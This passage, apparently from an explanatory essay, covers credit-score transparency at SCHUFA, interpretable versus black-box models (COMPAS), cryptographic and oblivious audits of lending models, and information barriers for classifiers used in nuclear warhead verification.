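He can use the public formula to work out why he has 695 points, but not why his rating fell. To explain the fall, someone would have to compare the new formula with the old one, which SCHUFA never published. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain a similar discrepancy to CK, but here the two results came from different scoring systems.

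Other people understood the criteria but objected to them. They lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider, and one asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Some said they felt forced to adapt their behaviour to the score. These complaints partly show that transparency works, because under the old system people could only have guessed that switching banks would lower their scores.

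A 22-year-old complained that the score penalized him for being young. According to a consumer guide by Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that age, origin, gender and name are not criteria. But the age of a credit card is a criterion, and another complainant wrote that people need to have had one for more than 15 years. If full points require this, someone who gets their first card at 18 can't earn them before turning 33. Age can therefore affect the score indirectly, just as Amsterdam's fraud model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently without using nationality.

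Incorrect data can also make a score wrong, even if the formula is correct. One man told the advice centre that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his address. SCHUFA would correct it only if he supplied an official certificate, which he would have to pay for. He could at least see the mistake, which is often impossible with a secret score.

vzbv wants lawmakers to clarify how people can find out whether a score will get them a loan or a phone contract. A new section of Germany's data protection act, due to take effect in November 2026, sets out rules on transparency and on the data that agencies may use for scoring. vzbv also asks whether those rules will reliably cover all the scores that companies buy from outside agencies.

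### Whether simple models are less accurate

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or late payments. If so, lenders could usually replace complicated secret scores with simple, public ones without making many more mistakes that harm customers. For important decisions, Rudin wants people to use models they can understand from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

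One of Rudin's reasons is that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, we could use the explanation instead. Another is that many different models often have almost the same accuracy, as the experiments on predictive multiplicity showed. If a task has thousands of good models, at least one may well be simple.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It is the score that ProPublica investigated. The company behind it keeps the formula secret and collects more than 100 pieces of information about each defendant. Rudin and colleagues used a computer search to find a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

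1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid similarly found in 2018, using the same data, that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a simple formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions was right about 67% of the time.

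Anyone can apply the rule list and see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one who has never committed an offence. A court might well reject it for that flaw. COMPAS could treat young men almost as harshly, and a defendant would be unable to tell.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in the data harder to correct. Rudin mentions Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who was denied parole despite an excellent record. He found an error in his COMPAS questionnaire but couldn't show how much it had affected his score.

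COMPAS is fairly easy to beat, however. About 45% of the defendants in the Florida data were arrested again, so someone who always predicted "no arrest" would be right 55% of the time. Neither the simple models nor COMPAS did much better than that. Future arrests depend on many things that aren't in the data, including where the police patrol, so a complicated model may not have been able to predict them much better than a simple one.

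The evidence on credit is less favourable to simple models. In 2015, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classification methods on eight credit datasets. Several predicted defaults more accurately than logistic regression, the simple weighted sum many lenders use. Combinations of different models did especially well. The improvements were mostly modest, but they can matter to a large lender. If a better model lowers the default rate on a million loans by 0.1 percentage points, the bank avoids 1,000 defaults.

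Black-box methods have since improved. TabPFN, a neural network presented in *Nature* in 2025, makes predictions from tables with up to 10,000 rows. In 2.8 seconds, it outperformed a combination of the best earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. This is good evidence that simple models don't always do as well, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a carefully designed credit score would lose.

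Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan have a theoretical objection to simple rules, which have to treat different people alike. For example, the invented lender takes 60 points both from someone who missed a payment while in hospital and from someone who never opens their bills. A more detailed model could tell them apart. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, under their assumptions, for any simple rule of this kind there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer to a disadvantaged group. But a lender that is free to build a complex model won't necessarily choose that one, and outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it had.

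I expect simpler scores to be only slightly less accurate for many credit decisions, but the difference has to be measured each time. SCHUFA could measure it by calculating its old and new scores for the same people on the same date, then checking which score better separated those who later repaid from those who didn't. The public formula isn't enough for this comparison because it contains no information about who repaid.

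## Auditing a lending model without seeing it

SCHUFA's customers can check their scores because the company has published its formula. A lender that keeps its formula secret can instead use cryptography to prove a fact about the formula, such as how much more often it approves white applicants than nonwhite ones.

Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ZK-SR117* with real US mortgage applications from 2022. They trained a small model to approve or reject applications and measured its approval gap, the difference between the two groups' approval rates. Statistical parity, the first test in Rotterdam, requires this gap to be zero. Their software produced 32 proofs, each covering a batch of 1,024 applications, or 32,768 in all. Making each proof took less than 4 seconds, and checking all 32 took less than 2. The proved gap was 0.0624, or about 6 percentage points, compared with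 a true gap of 0.0653 in the full test set of 102,477 applications.

Someone who checks the proofs learns the gap, but not the model's weights or anyone's income. But the researchers played both the bank and its supervisor, and a real audit would have to deal with a bank that tries to cheat.

### Why queries are not enough

An auditor could test a lender by sending it applications and comparing the answers, but this works only if the lender treats the auditor like any other customer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked which keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were searching for in its public library of advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up, so the regulators saw a cleaner service than the public did.

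A lender can do something similar with very few false answers. Suppose it approves 66% of one group and 54% of another, a gap of 12 percentage points, and the limit is 10. The auditor sends 500 applications, 250 from each group. If the lender recognises them, it can turn five rejections in the second group into approvals. This raises that group's rate by 5/250, or 2 points, and the lender passes.

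A lender can also answer honestly and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much damage this can do if the new model has to agree with the old one only on the cases the auditor inspected. The lender can widen the gap by approving people it had rejected in the favoured group and rejecting people it had approved in the other. If N people fall into these two categories, the auditor inspects B cases, and the larger group has s members, the gap can grow by at least

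(N − B) / s

With 10,000 applicants, half from each group, and the approval rates above, the lender rejected 1,700 people in the favoured group and approved 2,700 in the other, so N is 4,400. Even if the auditor picks the best possible 500 cases, the gap can grow by (4,400 − 500)/5,000, or 78 points, from 12 to 90. This worst case assumes the lender can choose any model. In experiments with ordinary classifiers, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases, which shrank as the audit grew but never disappeared.

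### Hiding which answers count

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues published a defence against false answers called an oblivious audit. The lender and the auditor agree on a large pool of applications, and the lender labels all of them. The auditor then retrieves a random selection of the labels without the lender learning which ones.

The last step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the lender's answers to four applications are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0 in encrypted form. The lender multiplies each encrypted number by its own answer and adds up the results, which some types of encryption allow without decrypting anything. The sum is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can read. The lender does the same calculation for every answer, so it can't tell which one the auditor wanted.

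Retrieving one answer from a database with room for a million yes-or-no answers takes about a millisecond. The lender also sends a short digest of the database beforehand, so it cannot change the answers during the audit.

Suppose the lender in the example has to label 10,000 applications, half from each group, and the auditor secretly uses only 500 of them. To lower the gap by 2 points across the whole pool, the lender has to falsify 100 of the 5,000 answers for the second group, 20 times as many as the five it needed before.

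This doesn't make the cheating easier to detect by itself, because 5 out of 500 and 100 out of 10,000 are both 1%. Suppose the auditor already knows the real answers to k cases, for example because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer, and the lender can't recognise them. If the lender falsifies a share f of all answers, the chance that the auditor notices is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 50 such cases and 1% false answers, this is about 40% for either type of audit.

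Random sampling helps the auditor mainly because the lender can't be sure how large the gap in the sample will be. With 100 false answers, the gap in the pool is exactly 10 points, but the gap in a random sample of 500 varies by about 4 points either way, so the lender would fail about half the time. To be 95% sure of passing, the lender has to lower the gap in the pool to about 3 points. That takes roughly 450 false answers, or 4.5% of the pool, which raises the auditor's chance of noticing to 90%.

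Godinot and colleagues found smaller gains in their tests, where the pool was only twice the size of the audit. For a gender gap in data on credit card customers, the lender needed 152 false answers instead of 38, and 50 known cases raised the chance of detection from 20% to 36%. For a racial gap in the COMPAS data, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. When the smaller group made up 8% of the pool, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, which is still too low to be much of a deterrent.

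The lender still knows the pool, so it could label all 10,000 applications with a fairer model than the one it uses for customers. Only the cases with known answers would reveal the substitution. To rule this out, the auditor has to make the lender commit to a single model.

### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. It has to be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning the sender can't change them later.

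One common kind, the Pedersen commitment, is short enough to write out. To commit to a number m, the lender picks a random number r and publishes

C(m) = gᵐ × hʳ

Here g and h are public numbers, and the result is the remainder after dividing by an enormous prime. The commitment is hiding because for any other m, some r would give the same result. It is binding because finding such an r would require solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. The lender can later open the commitment by revealing m and r, which anyone can check against the formula.

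The invented lender starts at 300 points, adds 10 for every 100 euros of monthly income and subtracts 60 for every late payment. It can publish commitments to 300, 10 and −60 without revealing them. If it changes the formula, the old commitments no longer match it, so they serve as a version number that the lender can't fake. Such a version number would have helped the researchers who relied on Perspective.

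Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents. Anna has an income of 2,000 euros and one late payment, so she can calculate

C(300) × C(10)²⁰ × C(−60) = C(300 + 200 − 60) = C(440)

Anna can do this without knowing any of the weights. If the lender opens only this last commitment, she learns that her score is 440 and that it came from the committed formula. But three such scores can be enough to work out the formula, as the same example showed earlier, so the lender would rather prove that Anna scored below 500 without revealing her score.

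### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover can always do this, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false statement.

The basic trick is to answer an unpredictable question with a disguised number. Suppose the lender has committed to a secret number x and wants to prove that it knows x:

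1. The lender picks a random number k and sends a commitment to it.
2. The auditor sends back a random number c.
3. The lender replies with k + c × x, and does the same for the random numbers in the two commitments.

The auditor can combine the two commitments into a commitment to k + c × x and check the reply against it. Since k is random and secret, the reply could be any number and reveals nothing about x. A lender that didn't know x could prepare a correct reply only by guessing c in advance, and c has far too many possible values for a guess to be practical.

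Proofs of more complicated statements use similar steps. To prove that Anna's score of 440 is below 500, the lender shows that 499 − 440 = 59 isn't negative. It commits separately to each digit of 59 written as a ten-digit binary number, 0000111011. It then proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they give the right total. The auditor learns that the difference is between 0 and 1,023, but not that it is 59.

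For a neural network, software turns the calculation into additions and multiplications, and handles steps like ReLU by looking up values in a table. It also rounds the weights to whole numbers, so the proof applies to a slightly altered model. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that the prover and auditor don't need to exchange messages. The prover can calculate the auditor's random number from its own first message, using a scrambling function whose output it can't control. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check at any time.

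### From the audit to each decision

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe how these tools fit together for an insurance company that approves or denies claims. For a lender, the sequence would be:

1. The lender commits to its model.
2. It proves to the auditor that the committed model has the required property, such as an approval gap below 5 percentage points. The auditor can then sign the commitment.
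3. With every later decision, it sends the applicant a proof that the result came from the committed model and the applicant's own data.

The third step prevents the model change that Verma and colleagues worry about. It also provides what Kroll and colleagues called procedural regularity, because every applicant can check that the lender used the announced rule, even though nobody outside the company can read that rule.

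The proof covers only the calculation. If the lender has the wrong income on file, the proof can be valid and the decision still wrong, so applicants also need to see the data the lender used. And if an employee can overrule the model, the proof doesn't show whether the employee treats all applicants alike.

Producing a proof for every decision can take a lot of computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an approach that takes less, which is to prove only a random sample. The provider makes a record of all its outputs that it can't alter later, then proves the ones the auditor selects. If a lender used a different model for 1% of its decisions, 300 randomly chosen proofs would expose it with 95% probability, by the rule of three. But a rejected applicant whose case isn't in the sample gets no proof.

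### What the mortgage experiment built

Uddin and colleagues carried out the second step of this sequence and part of the first, but not the third. They are open about which parts exist:

| | Built and tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the model | A checking key that fits one version of the model | A separate commitment to the weights |
| Choosing the applications | A selection determined by a fixed, published string | A string that nobody can predict, with proof that the bank used it |
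| Fixing the pool | – | A commitment to all the applications before the selection |
| Properties | Approval gap and calibration error | Accuracy, robustness and changes in the applicants over time |

When the researchers retrained the model and checked the old model's proof with the new checking key, the software rejected the proof, as it should. But a supervisor still can't confirm that the key belongs to the model the bank uses for its customers.

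The string determines the applications used in the audit, because a bank that could choose them would pick ones that made its model look good. The proposal is to derive the string from a public source of random numbers, such as the one run by NIST. A supervisor who wanted to help a bank could still wait for a convenient number, so the dates for drawing numbers would have to be fixed in advance. In the experiment, the researchers wrote the string themselves.

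Sample size was a practical problem. The first attempt used 64 applications, only 12 of them from nonwhite applicants, and its estimate of the gap was far off. Larger samples overloaded the proof software, whose results were off by 98% on average when it added up 8,192 applications at once. Splitting the sample into batches of 1,024 and adding up the batch results solved this.

Audits of small samples would also miss many violations. Uddin and colleagues simulated a supervisor who allows a gap of 5 percentage points and flags a bank only when a larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When the true gap was 7 points, the supervisor flagged the bank 13% of the time with 1,024 applications, 41% with 8,192 and 89% with 32,768. The mortgage model would narrowly fail this test, because its proved gap was 6.2 points and the cut-off for its sample size is about 6.

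One batch repeatedly failed because of a single application. Its ratio of loan to property value was about 2,900 standard deviations from the average, so it was probably a code for missing data. The researchers set limits for extreme values, published them and started again. This lowered the true gap from 0.0911 to 0.0653, a change about nine times as large as the difference between the proved and true values. They attribute the drop to the outlier, though the limits also changed other extreme values. A supervisor would have to approve data-cleaning rules like these in advance, because a bank could otherwise pick the ones that make it look best.

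The second property, calibration error, measures how far the model's probabilities are from how often it is right. The proved value was within 0.0004 of the value calculated directly from the same applications. The cryptography worked just as well even though the model was very poorly calibrated. Its calibration error was 0.33, which means its probabilities were off by an average of 33 percentage points.

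The proofs also reveal more than whether the bank passed, because the software publishes approval counts for each batch. Uddin and colleagues estimate that ten pass-or-fail results every quarter would reveal at most 40 bits of information a year, far too little to reconstruct a model, but their estimate doesn't cover the published counts.

### Testing on fresh data

A valid proof can still mislead if the provider knows the test cases in advance. Luck and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a model certified as over 99% accurate on known audit data could score below 30% on fresh data. Six of the nine published audit schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but it proves only how a model performs on one dataset.

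The remedy is to make the audit data independent of both the model and its training data, which depends on doing things in the right order:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. Only then does the auditor draw a random sample from the population the model will serve, and send it to the provider.
3. The provider proves that the committed model meets the requirement on this sample.

The auditor draws the sample after the model is fixed, so the provider can't adapt the model to it. The sample is therefore as good a guide to new cases as any other random sample, however the provider built the model. The auditor doesn't have to inspect the training data or look for signs of cheating.

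Luck and colleagues also calculated how large the sample has to be. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is t and the auditor passes any model whose error rate on n fresh cases is at most t + δ, where δ is a small margin. The chance of failing a model whose true error rate is t or lower is then at most

2 × e^(−2nδ²)

The same limit applies to the chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ. For example, if t is 5% and δ is 1 percentage point, 40,000 fresh cases keep both chances below 1 in 1,000. The auditor passes models with up to 6% errors in the sample, and a pass means that the true rate is almost certainly no higher than 7%. With only 10,000 cases, δ has to be 2 points to keep both chances that low, and a pass then means that the true rate is almost certainly no higher than 9%.

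The auditor can use each sample only once, because the lender has to see the cases to produce the proof and could fit its next model to them. Every new version therefore needs a new sample, which is awkward for a lender that retrains often. Testing whether the model predicts defaults correctly is especially slow, because it can take years to find out who repays. The approval gap is easier to test, since it requires only new applications and the applicants' groups.

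The design in *ZK-SR117* doesn't fully meet this standard. Even with the proposed commitment to the pool, the applications would come from the bank's own records, so the bank could have trained its model on them. Selecting from them unpredictably doesn't solve this problem. It hardly matters for a model with five learned numbers, which can't memorise thousands of applicants, but a large model could. An auditor could require applications that arrived after the bank committed to its model.

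The remedy also doesn't work for every property. If a provider wants to prove that it trained a model in a way that protects people's privacy, the proof has to be about the training data, which the provider necessarily chooses. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could digitally sign their own record, but leave open how to do this efficiently.

### Letting the provider do most of the work

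Judging the results sometimes takes the most work in an audit. For example, an experienced loan officer might have to read each rejected application and decide whether the model was right. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of this work to the provider without having to trust the provider.

In the simplest version, the auditor sends the provider a random sample of cases. The provider has every case judged and returns the judgements, and the auditor has a few of the cases judged again. Suppose a lender returns 10,000 judgements and claims an error rate 2 percentage points below the true one. At least 2% of the judgements must be false, so rechecking 150 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false judgement.

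The auditor saves more work as the required precision increases. To measure an error rate twice as precisely, the provider has to judge four times as many cases, but the auditor has to recheck only twice as many. Couteau and colleagues proved that the auditor can't do much better than this.

They also proved that no exchange with the provider can reduce the number of fresh cases the auditor has to collect from a real population. Artificial cases are easier to obtain. If both sides use the same public program to generate them, a lottery number drawn after the model is fixed can determine the whole test set. The provider then has the cases judged once, and any number of auditors can recheck a few of them. But the generated cases may represent real applicants poorly, especially those from small groups.

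Honest experts can also disagree. If the two sides' loan officers differ on 3% of cases, the method works only for differences of more than 6 percentage points. It also assumes that the provider can't change the model during the audit, which a commitment could ensure.

### Costs by model size

Proving a property of a larger model takes longer, but it can now be done for networks with millions of learned numbers. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves robustness guarantees, like those for the aircraft networks, about networks whose weights stay secret. An earlier system could handle only about 100 learned numbers because its proving time grew exponentially with network size.

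PANDA is faster because it separates finding a guarantee from proving it. The owner first calculates straight-line bounds for each unit in the ordinary way, using CROWN, the method behind the verifier α,β-CROWN. The owner then produces a cryptographic proof that covers only whether the lines are valid and lead to the guarantee. A ReLU bends only upwards, so a line that meets it at both ends of a range can't fall below it in between, and checking the two ends is enough. For units with an S-shaped output, checking four points is enough.

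These are the times for the mortgage model and for some of PANDA's networks:

| Model | Learned numbers | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage model | 5 | Approval counts for 1,024 applications | Under 4 seconds | About 0.04 seconds |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Robustness around one input | 20 to 23 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Digit classifier | 1.9 million | Robustness around one input | 1.7 minutes | 5 seconds |
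| Larger digit classifiers | 2.9 million | Robustness around one input | 4 to 6 minutes | 10 to 14 seconds |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because it concerns a different property. CROWN alone takes about half a second for the largest networks, so keeping the weights secret makes the computation 500 to 700 times slower.

The PANDA figures are also slightly too low. To keep the program simple, Zhong and colleagues timed a version without the step that makes the proofs zero-knowledge. They expect that step to increase proving time by a small constant factor. The proofs reveal the network's layout but not its weights. Each proof covers only one input, so a hospital that wanted guarantees for 1,000 patients would need 1,000 proofs.

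Uddin and colleagues describe FairZK, a system that proves a limit on the fairness gap from a model's weights and summary statistics, without running the model on each applicant. This lets it handle models with tens of millions of parameters. It can't measure properties such as calibration, which require comparing individual predictions with actual outcomes.

The type of model can matter more than its size. Uddin and colleagues also tried a gradient boosting model with just ten small trees, but their proof software rejected it before starting the proof because it didn't support decision trees. Rotterdam's 500-tree welfare model was also a gradient boosting model, as are many models that banks use. Other researchers have written proof systems for decision trees, but a bank with a gradient boosting model would have to add tree support to this popular tool before it could repeat the mortgage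 experiment.

### Hardware, people and encrypted computation

Cryptographic proofs compete with other ways of checking a secret model. Each asks people to trust something different:

| Method | What people have to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Slow for large models |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer | Past security flaws |
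| Human auditor | The auditor's honesty, skill and discretion | Slow, and exposes the model and data |
| Encrypted computation | The encryption, and often that the parties follow the rules or don't collude | Slow, and may require changes to the model |

With trusted hardware, the bank runs the audit in a sealed part of a processor, which issues a certificate identifying the program it ran. This is almost as fast as ordinary computing and much easier to set up than a proof. But researchers have broken into such chips, for example with the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks on Intel's version. Uddin and colleagues leave the choice to supervisors and don't claim that their method is better overall.

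The usual solution today is a human auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. The auditor receives the model and often the customer data, and the review takes weeks or months. Each additional reviewer increases the risk of a leak. Uddin and colleagues think the most common failure in practice is that a nominally independent reviewer approves a model without really examining it. Cryptography can prove who signed the approval, but not that the signer examined the model.

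People also have to make judgments that a proof can't settle, such as whether 5 percentage points is a sensible limit. If the limit is too generous, the bank can prove that it complies and still treat applicants unfairly.

With encrypted computation, the auditor can send encrypted applications, and the lender runs its model on them without seeing what they contain. Godinot and colleagues consider this stronger than their own method because the lender never sees a pool of test cases. But it is much slower and often requires replacing parts of the model with simpler approximations. It also doesn't show by itself that the lender ran the right model, so the lender still needs to provide a commitment and a proof.

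Other methods divide the calculation among several computers so that no single computer holds all the information. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite one that took about 22 seconds with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion learned numbers. This is much faster than a full proof, but it fails if the computers' owners collude, and it detects cheating only with some probability. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs are worth using mainly for occasional audits on demand, when both secrecy and certainty matter.

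None of these methods guarantees that the data is real. Amsterdam could have used a commitment and a proof to show that the totals it gave the journalists came from a particular set of records, but not to show that those records described real applicants. Uddin and colleagues propose tying the records to reports that banks already have to file with the government and that are risky to falsify.

### Whether regulators accept such audits

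No US banking regulator appears to accept cryptographic proofs in place of an ordinary review. Uddin and colleagues write that the systems their method needs, such as a public register of proofs and digital signatures for bank examiners, don't yet exist at the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

ZK-SR117 takes its name from SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on how banks should check their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April, before the paper came out. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same change for national banks.

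The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards" and that supervisors won't criticise banks for not following it. Banks therefore have less reason to pay for proofs that they comply with the guidance.

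The EU's AI Act requires evidence that high-risk systems meet its standards. Scaramuzza and colleagues present proofs as one kind of evidence that auditors could use, but people would still decide whether a system complies. A regulator could start by accepting a proof for a single number, such as the approval gap, and continuing to review everything else by hand.

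## Classifying nuclear warheads without revealing their design

When inspectors use a classifier to check a nuclear warhead, both countries can know every detail of the classifier, but the warhead's design must stay secret. This differs from a lending audit, where the lender's model is secret.

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their warheads. The host, the country that owns the weapon, presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a warhead. The inspector, from the other country, has to be sure that it isn't a dummy, because the host could dismantle a dummy and keep the real weapon. Radiation measurements can show whether the warhead is real, but they also reveal what it contains and how its layers are built. The host wants to hide this information from a rival, and many lawyers and officials think the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids sharing it.

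*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no country has yet tried to verify the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement. Earlier treaties between Washington and Moscow focused on missiles and bombers. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026, so the methods below are research for a possible future treaty.

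### Information barriers

An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that lets a device take a secret measurement but shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. The host may fear a hidden memory that stores the measurement, and the inspector may fear a hidden switch that turns the light green.

Even a light that accurately reports the test result can leak information. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, describe a hypothetical treaty item that contains caesium and a secret second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The light shows "valid" if the radiation level is in the range for genuine items. If the inspector already suspects that the container holds either a genuine item with yttrium or a fake with cobalt, the light also reveals information about the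 isotope. At one setting, the leak could reach nearly 0.8 bits, where 1 bit would identify the isotope with certainty. A much narrower range leaked very little, but based on the paper's count rates, it would also reject about half of the genuine items.

Some systems compare the inspected object with a reference warhead, known as a golden copy. This works only if the golden copy is genuine. Inspectors could take it from a randomly chosen missile, but Padilla, Komkov and colleagues think this could work only for land-based missiles under constant watch (*List Mode Inference Using Linear Classifiers for Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). An earlier treaty gave hosts up to six hours' notice of an inspection, long enough to swap in a fake.

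Other systems check for an attribute, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. They don't need a golden copy, but they usually have to analyse more sensitive data.

### The buffered classifier

Radioactive materials emit gamma rays with characteristic energies. A detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse whose height indicates the ray's energy, and software normally sorts the pulses into channels by height and counts the pulses in each channel. The counts form a spectrum, from which an expert can work out much of what the source contains.

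Komkov, Hecht and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification*, designed a classifier that never stores the spectrum. Most of the team works at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The device would work like this:

1. The detector registers a pulse, and its energy puts it in one of 8,127 channels.
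2. Each channel has a list of learned weights. The device adds this channel's weights to a short list of running totals, the buffer.
3. The device discards the pulse and waits for the next one.
4. After a preset number of pulses, a small neural network classifies the buffer as "weapons-grade" or "not weapons-grade". The inspector sees only this label.

If xᵢ is the number of pulses in channel i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects channel i to buffer number j, the buffer ends up as

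aⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ

where bⱼ is a learned constant. If a channel's weight is 0.2, three pulses add 0.6 to the total, whether the device adds them one at a time or all at once. The researchers could therefore train the classifier on complete simulated spectra, even though the finished device would never assemble one.

This works only because the first layer is linear. Applying a nonlinear function such as a ReLU to 3 and −2 and then adding the results gives 3, but applying it to their sum gives 1. The small network at the end can contain nonlinear steps because it runs only once, on the finished buffer.

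Training has two objectives. One is to classify correctly, which Komkov and colleagues measure by cross-entropy, the penalty that NIST used to score its backdoor detectors. The other is to make the spectrum hard to recover. During training, the program tries to work backwards from the buffer:

x̂ = W⁺(a − b)

Here W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the weight table, and x̂ is the spectrum with the smallest sum of squares that would produce this buffer. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the mean squared difference between x̂ and the real spectrum.

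### Results on simulated spectra

Komkov and colleagues had no warhead data and didn't want any, because their work was meant to be open to researchers in every country. They used a published method to generate random spheres of uranium or plutonium inside layers of shielding, then used software to simulate what a germanium detector would register. The "weapons-grade" class required at least 90% uranium-235 or 94% plutonium-239. The other class contained lower grades of both metals and random mixtures of 184 medical, industrial and natural isotopes.

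Training used 72,857 spectra, a tenth of them to monitor progress, and testing used another 8,096. The best buffered classifier was right about 86% of the time, averaged over the two classes. A similar network without the buffer reached 89%, so the buffer lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The best buffered classifier had a buffer of 1,024 numbers, an eighth of the number of channels, but much smaller buffers also did quite well.

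The related paper by Padilla and colleagues reports 83% because it tests a simpler classifier, with no neural network after the linear layer. That classifier was also trained on only 41,595 spectra, so the simpler design may not account for the whole difference.

The simulated spectra had no random counting noise, the background radiation was always that of Albuquerque, and the detector's energy scale was perfect. Real measurements would probably lower all three accuracy figures.

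### Can someone recover the spectrum?

The inspector isn't supposed to see the buffer, but a hidden memory might keep a copy, so it matters how much the buffer reveals. Komkov and colleagues showed many reconstructed spectra to human analysts, who couldn't identify any of them. They left a proof for a later paper.

A tiny version of the problem has two channels and a single buffer number:

a = 2x₁ + x₂

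Suppose the object produces 30 pulses in the first channel and 40 in the second. The buffer then holds 2 × 30 + 40 = 100. But 50 and 0 would also give 100, as would 20 and 60. In all, 51 pairs of whole numbers fit, and the buffer doesn't show which is right. The real buffer fits far more combinations, because it provides at most 1,024 equations for 8,127 unknowns.

Now suppose someone knows that the device stops after 70 pulses. Then x₁ + x₂ = 70, and the only combination that fits is 30 and 40. This assumption is plausible because the real device also counts a preset number of pulses.

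The pseudo-inverse doesn't use this knowledge. For a buffer of 100 it gives 40 and 20, which are wrong in both channels and don't add up to 70. The analysts therefore saw the results of a rather weak attack, and a large reconstruction error doesn't show that a better attack would fail.

Knowing the total isn't enough to recover 8,127 channels, but an expert also knows that counts can't be negative and that every isotope produces peaks at known energies. If a spectrum were a mixture of 20 known patterns, 20 suitable buffer numbers would be enough to work out the amount of each, and the buffer may have 1,024.

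In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) show how much such knowledge can reveal with a different kind of measurement. Their simulated X-ray detector records only one number per measurement, the total radiation that passes through the object. They divided the object into 8,000 small cubes and took 1,030 measurements with 1% noise, which is too few to determine each cube's density separately. But they assumed that the object was a sphere with a known centre, which left one density for each distance from the centre, and they could then reconstruct its layers. Inspectors would take far fewer measurements, so this doesn't break the X-ray method, but it shows that having fewer measurements than unknowns doesn't guarantee secrecy.

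### A linear classifier with open weights

The classifier that Padilla and colleagues tested stores even less. It keeps four running scores, one each for weapons-grade uranium, weapons-grade plutonium, a combination of the two metals, and everything else. Each pulse adds its channel's four weights to the scores, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. It picked the correct class 73% of the time. The 83% figure is only for telling weapons-grade material from everything else.

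Both sides can read all the weights, and the design assumes that the inspector may also see the four final scores, which reveal much less than 1,024 numbers would. But a host who wants to cheat can use the weights to calculate in advance which mixture of ordinary isotopes would get a high "plutonium" score.

The most common mistake was to label other material as weapons-grade uranium. Much of that material was uranium enriched to just under 90%, which has almost the same spectrum. The difference between 89% and 90% might not matter under a treaty, so some of these errors would be harmless. Uranium is also hard to recognise because its gamma rays are weak and even thin shielding can hide them.

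Padilla, Valencia and colleagues (2020) built a related hardware device from commercial parts, using weights of only −1, 0 and 1, and described it in *Prototype for Unclassified Radioisotope Algorithm*. It was over 95% accurate, with fewer than 5% false positives, but the task was to recognise barium and radium as stand-ins for plutonium and uranium.

### Comparing encrypted measurements

Another design from 2023 compares the object with a golden copy while keeping both measurements encrypted. It uses homomorphic encryption, which also lets a lender in an oblivious audit calculate with numbers it can't read.

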